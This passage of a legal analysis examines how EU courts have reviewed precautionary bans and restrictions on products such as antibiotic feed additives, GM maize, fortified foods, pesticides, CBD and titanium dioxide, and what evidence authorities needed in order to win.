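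The Council took most of its reasons from the committee's opinion. The committee had acknowledged that dangerous hospital bacteria were becoming resistant to existing drugs, that bacteria resistant to virginiamycin also resisted the streptogramins used to treat people, and that a reservoir of resistance genes in animals was a cause for concern. The Council added the rat study and reports by international and national bodies, several of which had recommended phasing out growth promoters that doctors also used or might come to use.

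Pfizer and its supporters accused the Council of distorting the committee's opinion. One accusation concerned a Dutch farmer who carried resistant *E. faecium* with the same genetic fingerprint as strains from his poultry. The committee had called it unsound to generalise from a single case. In the regulation, the Council conceded that one case did not permit a generalisation but treated it as an indication that others might confirm. The judges considered this a fair account of the committee's criticism and rejected the other accusations of distortion too. In their view, the institutions had drawn a different conclusion from the same data (paragraph 231).

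In several of these passages the judges pointed out that the committee had not excluded the transfer of resistance to humans. That is a sound answer to the charge of distortion, but it would be a weak reason for a ban. If failure to exclude a danger were enough to justify a ban, the rule against hypothetical risks would have little effect.

The rat study was the most awkward part of the Council's case because the Council had called it an important new element in the regulation's reasoning, although the committee had told the Commission that it contained nothing new. Pfizer argued that the Commission needed a second formal opinion before it could judge the study. The Council and the Commission replied that they had enough information, and that they had gone back to the committee, which had chosen to make a brief statement instead of giving an opinion. The judges had already noted that the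 rules did not oblige the institutions to seek a second opinion before departing from the first (paragraph 208).

The court's argument from democracy explains why politicians rather than scientists decide which risks are acceptable, but not why politicians may doubt a scientific forecast. The committee had forecast that waiting for more research would do no harm. The better reason to doubt this forecast is that resistance can hardly be undone, so monitoring may detect a rise promptly but still too late to save the drug. The committee had also focused its conclusion on Denmark, where these infections were unusually rare, while the Commission had to assess the risk for the whole Community.

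### Alpharma: a ban without an opinion

Alpharma complained that the committee had never assessed its product, bacitracin zinc. Doctors used it mainly on the skin and mucous membranes, and about 100 medicines authorised on the EU market contained it. It can poison the kidneys if it enters the bloodstream. One small study had suggested that it might work against bacteria resistant to vancomycin, but later studies found little effect.

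There was also very little research on whether using bacitracin in feed produced resistance in humans. Sweden, which had asked for the ban, had itself reported that the information was "too scarce for an assessment of the possible risks". A British government review had found no reported link. Dutch scientists thought there was enough evidence that bacitracin caused resistance in livestock, but they did not know how much growth promoters in general had added to resistance in people.

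The Commission had referred the Swedish request to the Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition, which left it to another body, the Scientific Steering Committee. The Commission had asked the Steering Committee for a general report on antibiotic resistance but expected the first conclusions only in mid-1999, after the Swedish deadline. The Court of First Instance did not accept this as an excuse, holding that the institutions cannot rely on organisational difficulties in committees they set up themselves and that the Commission could have required an opinion by a fixed date (paragraph 216 of *Alpharma*).

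No rule obliged the Commission to consult either committee, but the judges held that where the facts are scientifically complex, the institutions may withdraw an additive without a scientific committee's opinion "only in exceptional circumstances" and with adequate guarantees of scientific objectivity (paragraph 213). The Council argued that the standing committee of member-state representatives had examined the science. The judges answered that this committee's work could not replace an independent assessment, because it was a political body, it did not publish its scientific analysis, and the short reports of its meetings contained none of the structured analysis essential to scientific advice.

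The judges did accept the committee's opinions on the other three antibiotics in the regulation. They also accepted reports by bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO), the Dutch health council and a committee of the British House of Lords, which had drawn on many independent scientists.

The institutions had reasoned from these sources in two steps. They first adopted a general policy of ending all "dual use", meaning the use in animal feed of antibiotics that doctors also use or that breed cross-resistance to ones they use. Scientists very broadly agreed that these antibiotics posed the greatest danger of resistance in people, and Professor Ø. Olsvik, an expert witness for Alpharma, confirmed that most scientists agreed with the WHO's recommendations on them. The institutions then asked whether anything about bacitracin zinc justified an exception.

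Alpharma argued for an exception on two grounds. First, it said that many bacteria are naturally resistant to bacitracin, so using the antibiotic in feed could not make matters worse. The judges noted that this natural resistance was not universal and that scientists disagreed about its importance. Second, Alpharma argued that bacteria carry resistance to bacitracin only on their chromosomes, not on plasmids, the small pieces of DNA that bacteria readily exchange. But it conceded in its written answers that genes on chromosomes can also move to some extent. In any case, a resistant strain from animals could settle in the human gut without exchanging any genes.

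At the hearing, the judges asked the experts whether research on the other antibiotics could be applied to bacitracin. Alpharma's witnesses said that, from a strictly scientific viewpoint, only experiments on bacitracin itself could support reliable conclusions. Olsvik then accepted that a public authority assessing a risk could reasonably draw on the other research. This concession damaged Alpharma's case because the ban depended on applying that research to bacitracin.

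The judges never listed what made the circumstances exceptional. From paragraphs 314 to 317, it seems to have been the combination of a coherent policy for a whole class of drugs, the support of the great majority of scientists for that policy, and independent reports that could replace the missing opinion. The Council had also left four other antibiotics on the market because doctors did not use them and they were not known to cause cross-resistance, which helped to show that the Council was not pursuing zero risk.

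The shortage of evidence against bacitracin zinc did not help Alpharma, because the institutions could rely on evidence about other antibiotics in its class. Some of that evidence came from opinions in which the committee had found insufficient grounds for withdrawing the other drugs. This reasoning is sound only if the drugs in the class share the mechanism that causes the harm. Most scientists thought they did, although Alpharma's experts emphasised that each antibiotic has its own characteristics.

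### Costs, alternatives and unfinished research

Alpharma also argued that the ban was disproportionate. It said that bacitracin zinc helped prevent a gut disease in poultry, and that without it vets would prescribe stronger antibiotics that mattered far more to human medicine. The judges looked at Sweden, where farmers had serious trouble with animal health for about three years after its 1986 ban, then improved hygiene and ended up using fewer antibiotics overall. The judges acknowledged that Sweden was a favourable example, because it has few animals for its size and produced no more than 1.5 per cent of the Community's output. But they also noted that companies could not legally sell a feed additive as a treatment for disease, so Alpharma could not defend its product on that ground.

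Alpharma suggested two milder measures instead of a ban, controlling the sale of antibiotics to people without a prescription and phasing out bacitracin zinc. The judges answered that human misuse was a separate risk, which the EU could tackle as well as the risk from feed. They also found that Alpharma had not shown how a phase-out would protect the drug's effectiveness, given that resistance hardly ever reverses.

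Alpharma's most persuasive argument was its comparison with BSE. In 1996 the Commission had new scientific findings and faced a possible link to a fatal disease. In 1998 it had no new findings about bacitracin zinc, a drug with only limited medical use, and the Council itself allowed six more months of sales. Alpharma asked why the Council could not wait another six to twelve months for the research. The judges replied that resistance was spreading faster, that fewer new antibiotics were reaching the market, and that recent experiments on other drugs had improved understanding of how resistance moves. Farmers could also raise animals without growth promoters, though at a higher cost. Since health takes precedence over economic interests, the ban was not manifestly disproportionate. The six-month transition also helped the Council, as did its duty to review the ban, which the judges described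 as provisional.

The judges treated weighing costs and benefits as part of proportionality, and the Council accepted that it had to weigh them. The Council did not need to produce a separate document, because the Swedish, Dutch and other reports had already discussed what a ban would cost and how farming might adapt.

Alpharma had also helped fund the Commission's research programme on resistance, and it expected the institutions to wait for the results. The judges found that nobody had given it a precise assurance that they would. The institutions could put health ahead of finishing the research, even if the ban distorted the results. Like Tesauro in the BSE cases, the court refused to judge the decision with hindsight, so later findings, including what happened to resistance after the ban, could not affect the outcome.

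### Too much science or too little scrutiny?

Some critics of the two judgments have accused the judges of acting as a "super-expert". The court did compare the regulation with the committee's opinion almost sentence by sentence, discuss where bacteria carry their resistance genes, and question expert witnesses from both sides. Judges have no training in microbiology, and a court that examines the science this closely may end up deciding a scientific dispute while claiming only to review how others decided it.

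Other critics say the judges deferred too much. The clearest support for this view is in paragraph 301 of *Alpharma*. The Council's regulation had stated that bacitracin in feed "inevitably" increased the reservoir of resistance, and the judges conceded that the evidence did not entirely support so definite a conclusion. They upheld the ban anyway, because the institutions could at least have concluded that scientific opinion was divided.

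The charge that the judges were too deferential is stronger than the charge that they acted as a super-expert. They read the science closely, but only to check whether the institutions had looked at the relevant material, reported it fairly and had some serious scientific support. When experts disagreed, the judges did not decide which side was right, as a super-expert would have, and disagreement was usually enough for the Council to win. An institution that rejects scientific advice must give reasons of the same scientific level as that advice, but this is much easier than it sounds because it may take those reasons from the advice itself.

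## How much evidence is enough to act?

The evidence needed to act falls somewhere in the wide range between the proof that Pfizer demanded and the "mere conjecture" that the judges ruled out. Finding the threshold means comparing the evidence authorities had in later cases with whether they won.

### General worries and specific signs

In 1997 Norway refused to let Kellogg's sell cornflakes with added iron and three B vitamins, although the cereal was sold legally in other European countries. Norway is outside the EU but shares its single-market rules through the European Economic Area. Cases against Norway go to a separate court, the EFTA Court, which ruled on the cornflakes in Case E-3/00 (EFTA Court, 2002).

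The threshold looks very low at first. Where there are no common rules, a government may invoke the precautionary principle, and it is "sufficient to show that there is relevant scientific uncertainty" about the risk.

Norway still lost. Its food authority had refused to approve the fortified cereal mainly because Norwegians did not need the extra nutrients, which is no reason to think the cereal was dangerous. On appeal, the health ministry said that the absence of risk from the product itself did not settle the matter. It feared that equal treatment would force it to approve every similar application, until people ate too much of some nutrients. The EFTA Court called this prediction "too hypothetical and conjectural", because officials could judge each later application on its merits, taking into account everything already on the market.

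Norway had better evidence but produced it too late. Excess iron can harm people with haemochromatosis, an inherited disorder that makes the body store too much iron. The government counted 20,000 Norwegians who had inherited the genes for it from both parents and at least half a million with one copy. But it didn't submit a paper on iron until January 2000, in its last reply before the lawsuit, and it completed a comprehensive assessment only while the case was running. The judges had to decide the case on the situation in January 2000. They also found Norway inconsistent, since its brown whey cheese could contain more added iron than the cornflakes. Yet they saw no proof that Norway was in material breach at the time of the judgment, which suggests that the same evidence, gathered before the refusal, might have been enough.

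Two years later the EU's own Court of Justice drew a similar distinction in *Monsanto Agricoltura Italia SpA and Others v Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri* (2003), Case C-236/01. At the time, a company could market a novel food without a full safety assessment if the food was "substantially equivalent" to an existing one. The company only had to notify the Commission. Companies had used this simplified procedure for foods made from genetically modified (GM) maize. In August 2000 Italy suspended trade in several of these foods because they contained traces of protein from the inserted genes. Its national health institute had seen no apparent danger in eating them, but thought the traces made them ineligible for the simplified procedure.

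Italy relied on a safeguard clause that required "detailed grounds" for considering a food dangerous. Norway, which had recently lost the cornflakes case, supported a generous reading of the clause. According to the Spanish text of the judgment, *Monsanto Agricoltura Italia y otros* (2003), Norway argued that preliminary scientific indications giving reasonable grounds for fear should be enough, since so little was known about GM organisms.

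The judges came fairly close to that view. They repeated the sentence from the BSE cases (paragraph 111) and accepted that a government may act even when the data are too poor for the fullest possible assessment (paragraph 112). But the assessment it has must provide "specific evidence" that makes it reasonable to conclude, based on the most reliable data and the latest international research, that the measure is necessary to keep potentially dangerous foods off the market (paragraph 113).

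The evidence must therefore point to a specific risk. The Court of Justice of the European Union said it required no more than this because the shortcut involved only a limited safety check and measures under the clause were temporary. It left the Italian court to decide whether Italy had such evidence. Italy would have struggled to show this from the health institute's findings, because traces of an unfamiliar protein are a difference between two foods, and nobody had connected that difference to a particular harm. The General Court was still citing the passage in January 2024, in a case brought by Symphony Environmental Technologies.

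### When scientists had cleared the product

Growers used the fungicide fenarimol mainly on vines, apples, pears and other fruit. It was suspected of disrupting hormones. Under EU pesticide law, its maker, Gowan, had to show that it was safe enough to go on the list of permitted ingredients.

The United Kingdom, which assessed fenarimol on behalf of all the member states, favoured approval in 1996. The Commission then asked for a study of fish over their whole life cycle, and after that study the United Kingdom judged the long-term risk to fish acceptable without further measures. A working group of the member states' standing committee endorsed the assessment in January 2004. The EU's Scientific Committee on Plants, however, thought reduced fertility in male rats was relevant to humans, although it found no convincing evidence of most other reproductive effects.

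In October 2004 the European Commission recommended approving the fungicide fenarimol for ten years. After several governments objected, the Commission cut the period to seven years and then to 18 months. It also limited fenarimol to a few crops that had made up little of Gowan's sales, such as tomatoes, melons and greenhouse cucumbers. The company said this amounted to a ban. The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the restrictions in *Gowan Comércio Internacional e Serviços Lda v Ministero della Salute* (Case C-77/09, 2010).

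The judges acknowledged that the company's data had confirmed there was no unacceptable risk, but held that the remaining concerns were not "purely hypothetical" (paragraph 78). Some governments had presented scientific evidence in committee, and the Commission cited studies and reports on hormone disruption by "certain substances". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had also not finished its guidelines on testing for such effects.

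This evidence is thin. The judges did not describe the governments' evidence, and the Commission's reports were about a class of chemicals. The unfinished guidelines showed that the available tests might miss something, which is true of many substances. Oddly, the judges did not mention the reduced fertility in rats in this part of the judgment, although it was probably the best evidence against fenarimol. They were also more lenient than the EFTA Court about when an authority has to produce its evidence, since they took some of it from the Commission's written observations in the case.

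The Regulatory Review's *European Court of Justice Fails to Scrutinize Precautionary Principle* objects that the judges accepted the Commission's reliance on the principle without checking whether the Commission had done its analysis properly. That objection is fair, but some features of the case make the result easier to defend. The company, Gowan, had to show that its product was safe, the Commission had authorised the product for some uses, and Gowan could apply to renew the approval or have other uses assessed. These features don't strengthen the evidence, but they reduce the harm a wrong decision would do.

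### Correlation without proof of cause

The evidence was much better in *Pesce* (Joined Cases C-78/16 and C-79/16), although the measure was harsher. *Xylella fastidiosa* is a bacterium that blocks the vessels that carry a plant's sap. Scientists first found it in Europe in 2013, among olive trees in Puglia in southern Italy. In 2015 the Commission ordered member states to remove every potential host plant within 100 metres of an infected plant, even if it looked healthy. Olive growers near Brindisi sued, and an Italian court asked the Court of Justice whether the order was valid. The Court upheld it in June 2016, according to the press release *La Commission peut obliger les États membres à enlever tous les végétaux* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2016).

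Olive trees were drying out rapidly, but the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser on food and plant health, had not established for certain that the bacterium *Xylella* was the cause. The judges decided that "a significant correlation" between the bacterium and the disease, as quoted by Olive Oil Times, was enough to justify removing infected plants.

Felling the trees near infected ones needed further evidence, because nobody knew whether a particular healthy-looking tree was infected. The judges pointed out that a recently infected plant may have no symptoms, and that the insects that spread the bacterium fly about 100 metres on average. Dufour (2018), in *Between European Precaution and National Compensation*, notes that these data were also uncertain. The insects might fly further, and people or the wind might also spread the bacterium. The judges accepted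 a 100-metre felling radius as a limited response to these doubts, although the Commission could presumably have defended a somewhat wider one on the same data.

The Commission had also tried milder measures in 2014, but they failed to stop the bacterium in the north of the province of Lecce. No treatment could cure infected trees in the field. Where eradication was no longer possible, the Commission did not require growers to fell healthy trees near infected ones. The judges added that the Commission would have to amend the order if new research showed that felling healthy trees was unnecessary, and that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights might entitle owners to compensation in some circumstances.

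The judges did not rule that drastic measures need stronger evidence, though the comparison with *Gowan* might suggest it. They did examine the need to fell infected trees separately from the need to fell healthy ones, so an authority that imposes several restrictions would be wise to have evidence for each.

### A ban with almost no evidence of harm

Cannabidiol (CBD) is a compound in the hemp plant that does not make people high. French law allowed trade only in hemp fibre and seeds, which excluded oil extracted from the whole plant. Prosecutors charged two former directors of a company that sold CBD oil for electronic cigarettes, made from hemp grown legally in the Czech Republic.

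In Case C-663/18 (November 2020), the Court of Justice held that France could not ban CBD lawfully produced in another member state unless the ban was suitable and necessary for protecting public health. France did not have to prove that CBD was as dangerous as a narcotic, but the French courts had to examine the latest data and satisfy themselves that the alleged risk was real and not purely hypothetical.

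The Court formally left that question to them but hinted strongly at the answer. On the available data, CBD did not appear to harm health. France also apparently allowed synthetic CBD, which has the same properties. A government seriously worried about the compound would have been expected to restrict both forms.

### Do the formulas differ?

| Case | What the authority needed | What it had | Outcome |
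|---|---|---|---|
| Kellogg's (2001) | "Relevant scientific uncertainty", after a comprehensive assessment | No nutritional need, fear of later applications, late evidence on iron | Norway lost |
| *Monsanto Agricoltura Italia* (2003) | "Specific evidence" that the measure was necessary | Traces of protein, no identified harm | Left to the Italian court |
| *Gowan* (2010) | Concerns that were not "purely hypothetical" | Favourable assessment, effects in rats, unfinished test guidelines | Commission won |
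| *Pesce* (2016) | Likelihood of real harm if the uncertain risk materialised | Correlation, insects' flight range, failure of milder measures | Commission won |
| C-663/18 (2020) | A real risk, supported by the latest data | Little or no sign of harm | Left to the French courts |

The wording of the test varies more than its substance. In each case the authority needs to identify a possible harm and assess it with good, recent science. It may then act if the assessment does not settle whether the risk exists or how great it is. The EFTA Court's phrase "relevant scientific uncertainty" looks weaker on its own, but a few paragraphs later the court requires a comprehensive evaluation, in terms that the Court of Justice of the European Union nearly repeats at paragraphs 75 and 76 of *Gowan*.

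Tests that sound stricter also tend to allow action under uncertainty. In *Greenham and Abel* (2004), another case about added vitamins and minerals, the Court of Justice said that a state could refuse authorisation only if a detailed assessment demonstrated a "genuine risk". It immediately added that the state could still act if the assessment showed that the existence of the risk was uncertain.

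Paragraph 76 of *Gowan* permits restrictions if the "likelihood of real harm to public health persists should the risk materialise". This phrase mainly excludes trivial harms. Despite the word "likelihood", it is hardly a test of probability, because a health risk that materialises has by definition harmed somebody. The cornflakes judgment refers to "considerable" harm, which is perhaps a slightly higher threshold.

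A larger difference is who has to persuade the judges. A government that blocks another member state's goods has to justify the barrier, whereas a company that challenges a Commission measure has to show a manifest error. If France had banned fenarimol on its own, on the evidence in *Gowan*, it might well have lost.

### When a statute sets its own threshold

The safeguard clause in the Italian case required only "detailed grounds", which the judges could interpret in light of the precautionary principle. Other statutes give judges much less room to do this. Article 34 of the EU's 2003 regulation on GM food and feed allows emergency measures against an authorised product only where it is "evident" that the product is likely to pose a serious risk to health or the environment.

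France encountered this clause when it banned the planting of MON 810, a maize that Monsanto had modified to produce its own insecticide. The EU had authorised the maize in 1998. France relied instead on the safeguard clause in the directive on releasing GM organisms into the environment, which again required only detailed grounds. Monsanto SAS and other seed companies challenged the ban. In September 2011, in Joined Cases C-58/10 to C-68/10, the Court of Justice held that France had used the wrong clause and that only Article 34 applied, because of how the companies had registered the maize.

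A state acting under Article 34 therefore had to show urgency and a significant risk that clearly endangered health or the environment, and it needed new evidence from reliable scientific data (paragraph 76). The judges repeated the usual rules that a state cannot act on a hypothetical risk and must assess the risk as completely as the circumstances allow (paragraph 77). So even under this test, a state does not have to prove that harm will occur, but it must show that a serious risk is plainly likely, not just that nobody has ruled it out. France's highest administrative court annulled the ban that November.

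Italy tried another argument over the same maize. It had asked the Commission for emergency measures, citing new Italian studies, but EFSA found nothing in them that undermined its earlier conclusions about safety. The Italian government banned the maize itself in 2013. EUbusiness reports that Giorgio Fidenato, an Italian farmer, and others planted it in 2014 despite the ban and were prosecuted. The criminal court asked whether a state could take emergency measures on the basis of the precautionary principle itself, as the General Food Law defines it.

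In September 2017, the Court of Justice ruled in Case C-111/16 that it could not, as Advocate General Bobek (2017) had proposed in *Giorgio Fidenato et autres*. EU Law Radar summarises the ruling as meaning that "the precautionary principle alone does not lower that threshold", and that neither Italy's ban nor the prosecution could stand.

A general principle of EU law ranks above a regulation, but the judges did not treat this regulation as conflicting with the precautionary principle. GM foods must go through a full scientific assessment before they are authorised for sale, so the legislature had already applied precaution at that stage and could reasonably require more evidence before a single state reopened the question of their safety. In the Italian case of 2003, which fits this explanation well, the judges asked less of the government partly because the products had undergone only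 a limited check.

The explanation does not account for virginiamycin, which had been on the market for decades when the Council withdrew it. Nobody required the Council to show an evident risk. The difference lies partly in the wording of the legislation and partly in the fact that the Council was changing the rules for the whole market, whereas Italy was departing from them on its own.

Someone who thinks a statutory threshold is too high can ask the Court to declare the provision invalid for disregarding the precautionary principle, but the Court's lenient review of the pesticides regulation in Case C-616/17 suggests that such a challenge would be hard to win. Changing the statute is more promising. In 2015 the EU gave member states a separate power to restrict the planting of GM crops on grounds such as land use or farm policy, without having to show a risk. The same reasoning should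 apply to the thresholds in other product laws, including the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence.

### The uncertainty paradox

Marjolein van Asselt and Ellen Vos raised a more basic difficulty in *The Precautionary Principle and the Uncertainty Paradox* (2006), with *Pfizer* as their main example. They argue that authorities and courts keep asking scientists for conclusive answers about uncertain risks, even though people increasingly accept that science cannot provide such answers. The precautionary principle exists for cases where the evidence is inconclusive, but an authority needs evidence before it may use the principle, so experts end up having to prove that something is uncertain.

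It is often easy to show that scientists don't yet know whether a chemical harms people, because this only requires evidence about the state of research. In the BSE cases, one expert only had to point out that the data on muscle meat came from nine cattle. In *Gowan*, it was enough that the OECD was still writing its test guidelines, so the lack of an agreed method helped the Commission.

An authority needs some positive sign of harm as well as proof that scientists don't know enough about the risk, and researchers have to look for such signs. In *Pesce*, they had surveyed dying trees and studied how far the insects fly. If a product is too new for anyone to have studied, the authority may have only a plausible theory. The judges made some allowance for this in 2003 by accepting an incomplete assessment, but they still required specific evidence. The problem is worst under Article 34, because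 a serious risk can hardly be evident while scientists are still deeply uncertain about it.

Other critics have the opposite worry, that almost any uncertainty would be enough to justify action. *Gowan* is their best example. Scientists can nearly always ask for another study, and if an unfinished test method can support restricting a chemical that the official assessment has cleared, it is unclear how a company could remove the doubt.

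The other cases do not support such a broad claim. Norway lost despite uncertainty about iron, because it had not assessed the risk before refusing. France was unlikely to keep its ban on CBD merely by saying that more research was needed, and Italy's doubts about MON 810 were not enough to justify emergency measures. Garnett and Parsons (2017) compared fifteen laws and judgments in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* and found that the courts were more consistent than the legislators and tended to require plausible evidence of a potential hazard.

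In these later cases, though, the governments that acted alone lost or faced serious doubts from the judges, while the Commission won twice, once with strong evidence and once with weak. The sample is small, and the Court had let national governments act on very little evidence in *Eyssen* and *Melkunie*. But the critics' description fits the Commission much better than it fits a national government defending its own ban, because the Commission has wide discretion and the applicant must prove safety.

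## When do the courts strike precautionary measures down?

EU courts usually uphold a precautionary measure if the authority has some scientific support for its concern, because the judges do not ask whether they would have made the same decision. Authorities that lose have usually skipped a step that judges can check without resolving the scientific question, such as assessing the product or considering what a ban would cost.

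### A test that favours the authority

In *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018), a case about insecticides and bees, the General Court restated the limited review applied in earlier cases. The judges check only whether the Commission followed the procedural rules, stated the facts accurately, and avoided a manifest error of assessment or a misuse of powers. They overturn its choice of measure only if the Commission clearly exceeded its discretion.

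To prove a manifest error, a company must produce evidence that makes the authority's factual assessment "implausible" (paragraph 145). Showing that another conclusion is just as reasonable is not enough. Syngenta, one of the insecticide makers, relied on a British government report from March 2013. The report compared studies that had found harm to bees with studies that had not, and suggested that unrealistically high doses might explain the difference. The judges replied that the EU's food safety authority, EFSA, had already noted the high doses, and that the British had simply drawn different conclusions from the same facts.

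A misuse of powers is at least as hard to establish. Syngenta argued that political pressure had produced the restrictions, citing an internal Commission note that mentioned the "very high political sensitivity" of the subject. The judges answered that the Commission is a political body, which can and must consider political sensitivity when it sets its priorities.

As in *Pfizer*, the judges make up for the authority's discretion by requiring it to prepare its decision carefully and give adequate reasons. A company is therefore more likely to win by challenging how the authority reached its decision than by challenging the scientific conclusion.

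### Missing and faulty assessments

Dutch law banned the sale of foods with added vitamin A, vitamin D, folic acid, selenium, copper or zinc unless the authorities granted an exemption, which they did only if the extra nutrient met a nutritional need in the Dutch population. The government argued that for these nutrients the gap between a useful dose and a harmful one is narrow. The Commission took the Netherlands to the Court of Justice, which found an infringement in December 2004 (Case C-41/02).

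The Court accepted that a state may require authorisation in advance, but applied the same test as in the other cases on fortified food. The Dutch authorities had no comprehensive assessment showing that the foods they kept out posed a real risk, and the lack of a nutritional need was not a substitute for that assessment. Norway had lost the cornflakes case for much the same reason.

The Dutch argument about doses was a sensible start because it identified a hazard, but the risk also depends on how much of each nutrient people already eat and how much a fortified product would add. The government lost because it had not done enough to assess these amounts. The Court did not find that the foods were safe.

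An authority can also lose when it has a risk assessment, if its experts overlooked something important. Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paints, medicines, food and toys. In 2019, on the advice of the European Chemicals Agency's Committee for Risk Assessment, the Commission classified certain titanium dioxide powders as a suspected carcinogen when inhaled. Manufacturers and users challenged the classification, and the lower court annulled it in 2022.

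The case depended on the Heinrich study, in which rats inhaled titanium dioxide and developed lung tumours. Chambers' *Titanium Dioxide* describes the study as a decisive element of the committee's opinion. The dispute was about the density of the particles. Tiny particles clump together, and a clump contains gaps, so it takes up more room in a lung than the same weight of solid material. If the dust had simply overloaded the rats' lungs, the tumours would be much weaker evidence that the substance itself causes cancer. The committee had used a density that did not properly allow for the clumping.

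France and the Commission appealed. According to Mondaq's *Titanium Dioxide*, Advocate General Ćapeta recommended in February 2025 that the Court of Justice overturn the annulment. In August the Court of Justice (2025) upheld the annulment because the committee had not considered all the relevant factors when it assessed the study. But the Court also held that the lower court had gone too far by deciding for itself whether the committee's density value was appropriate, since that question required a scientific assessment.

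Judges may therefore find that experts ignored a relevant factor, but they are not allowed to decide what the experts should have concluded about it. This distinction is hard to apply, because a judge has to understand how density affects the result to tell that it is relevant. Bailleux, a legal scholar who commented on the ruling, thinks the Court's distinctions show that it is reluctant to carry out a genuine review for manifest error.

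The dispute was over the classification of a substance by its capacity to cause cancer, and whether the science behind that classification was sound. The Court's press release does not list precaution among the issues. The case is still a warning to authorities that rely on precaution, because the Commission adopted the committee's mistake when it adopted the committee's opinion.

### Old products and new evidence

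The drug companies in *Artegodan* sold amphetamine-related appetite suppressants that national authorities had authorised years earlier. In 1996 the Commission let the drugs stay on the market for short-term use under stricter conditions, but in March 2000 it ordered their withdrawal. The companies won in 2002, mainly because the Commission had no power to order this, though the judges also objected to its evidence.

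The Commission's medical advisers had changed their view of what an obesity drug should do. Under newer guidelines, a drug had to help patients keep weight off in the long term, and nobody had shown that these drugs did. But the advisers had no new evidence that the drugs were more dangerous or less effective than they had seemed in 1996. The judges held that a change in the experts' criteria could not justify a withdrawal unless it was based on new scientific data or information.

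The judges also held that a company must show that its medicine is safe and effective when it applies for an authorisation, but does not have to prove this again whenever someone raises a doubt. An authority that wants to withdraw the medicine must produce "solid and convincing evidence" that raises reasonable doubts about its safety or effectiveness. Under the precautionary principle, that evidence does not have to resolve the uncertainty.

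The Commission appealed and lost in July 2003 (Case C-39/03 P). The Court of Justice agreed that the Commission had lacked the power to act, so it did not rule on the reasoning about new evidence. Artegodan later sued for compensation and lost, first at first instance and again on appeal in 2012. A company can therefore lose years of sales to an unlawful withdrawal without being entitled to damages.

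The reasoning about new evidence came up again when the Commission restricted three neonicotinoid insecticides. Bayer made two of them, imidacloprid and clothianidin, and Syngenta made thiamethoxam. The EU had approved all three, but in 2008 and 2009 beekeepers lost colonies after farmers misused the insecticides. In early 2012 three studies reported effects at doses too low to kill bees outright. One study tracked honeybees with radio tags and found that many of those exposed to thiamethoxam never returned to the hive. In another, bumblebee colonies exposed to imidacloprid grew more slowly and produced 85 per cent fewer new queens (Bozzini and Stokes, 2018, *Court Upholds Restrictions on Neonicotinoids*). The third found that exposed bees foraged less.

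The Commission asked EFSA to reassess the risk. In January 2013 EFSA reported a high acute risk to bees from dust released during the sowing of treated seeds and, for some crops, from residues in nectar and pollen or in droplets that the plants exude. It also listed many gaps in the data. In May the Commission banned most outdoor uses on about 100 crops, including maize, rapeseed and sunflowers, and all use by non-professionals.

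Bayer argued that the 2012 studies contained nothing new except the radio tags. The General Court held that a more reliable method that confirms an earlier finding adds to knowledge because it makes the finding more certain. It also held that "new" means new since the last official assessment of the substance. Comparing each study only with the one published just before it might have excluded a series of small advances, even if together they gave good reason for concern. Mere repetition, unfounded suppositions and purely political considerations do not count as new knowledge (paragraph 162).

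Bayer had commissioned its own comparison of the research, but this rule greatly weakened it as evidence. Of the 35 studies it covered, 21 had appeared after the official assessments of the three insecticides, so they could not show what regulators already knew at the time.

Bayer appealed, and in May 2021 the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal (Case C-499/18 P). It found that the lower court had been too strict with the Commission, which may open a review of a pesticide's approval at any time, with or without new knowledge. The Commission needs scientific grounds only when it restricts or withdraws the approval, and those grounds can come from any scientific or technical source.

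The burden of proof followed *Artegodan*. The Commission had to show that the insecticides no longer met the conditions for approval, and it could do so with solid and convincing evidence that raised reasonable doubts. The burden then shifts to the company, which has to show that its product meets the conditions. The Court of Justice rejected Bayer's argument that a product that had already passed a full assessment deserved more protection than one that had not.

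As with the diet pills in *Artegodan*, the authority applied stricter criteria to an old product. But in *Artegodan* only expert opinion about good practice had changed, whereas the EU legislature itself had tightened the rules on bees. A pesticide now had to leave honeybees with "negligible" exposure or have no unacceptable effects on the survival and development of their colonies. The Commission also had new studies, and the Court of Justice emphasised in 2021 that stricter rules would not have been enough without new data that undermined the original approval.

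Scientists did not yet know how many bees a colony could lose before it was in danger. The Commission considered any loss above 3.5 per cent more than negligible, Bayer pointed to a draft figure of 7 per cent, and a study by Syngenta's employees put the threshold at over 20 per cent. Because they all accepted that heavy losses could harm a colony, the judges let the Commission act before anyone had established the figure.

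### Deadlines and the right to reply

An authority can increase scientific uncertainty by giving its experts too little time. The Commission wanted EFSA's assessment by the end of 2012, before the guidance on testing pesticides on bees was ready. The judges acknowledged that the deadline might leave EFSA unable to exclude some risks that did not exist. They accepted it anyway, because a longer study would have made the Commission wait for even a rough idea of how serious the danger was.

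Bozzini and Stokes use the deadline to criticise the way judges separate scientific assessment from political choice, because the Commission's political decision about speed affected what the scientists could find. This is a good objection, and it suggests that judges should examine deadlines closely. But the Commission had a reasonable answer here, since EFSA had about eight months and the pesticides regulation normally allows it three.

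The companies also complained that they had no chance to fill the gaps in the data, although they had been able to comment on EFSA's findings and on the draft restrictions. Bayer formally had nine days to comment on EFSA's findings, but it had received an almost identical version before Christmas, which gave it 35 days in all. Bayer sent a new 1,000-page study with its comments. The General Court held that the Commission could have its own staff read the study and did not have to send it to EFSA. New research to fill the gaps would have taken at least one or two years, and the right to be heard did not entitle the companies to delay the restrictions for that long.

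The same court had given companies more protection in earlier cases, where the producer had started the procedure and submitted a full file on its product. In those cases the Commission had to point out the main gaps and let the producer fill them, unless the matter was urgent. The judges held that these rulings did not apply to the neonicotinoid review because the Commission had opened it on its own initiative. This seems backwards from the company's point of view, since a producer that did not ask for the procedure has had less time to prepare for it.

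### Failing to consider what a ban would do

On 17 May 2018, the day it upheld the neonicotinoid restrictions, the General Court annulled most of the Commission's restrictions on another insecticide, fipronil. The Commission had adopted them in August 2013, also to protect bees. They allowed fipronil only in greenhouses and on the seeds of a few vegetables, such as leeks, onions and cabbages. BASF, which made fipronil, won because the Commission had not first compared the consequences of acting with the consequences of doing nothing (General Court, 2018, Case T-584/13).

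The judges held that this omission breached the precautionary principle, on which the Commission had relied. The Commission's own guidelines of 2000 said that precautionary measures require an examination of the benefits and costs, and the court held it to that condition. BASF's victory was only partial, because the Commission had also banned the sale and use of most seeds treated with fipronil, and BASF could not challenge that ban as it did not sell treated seeds.

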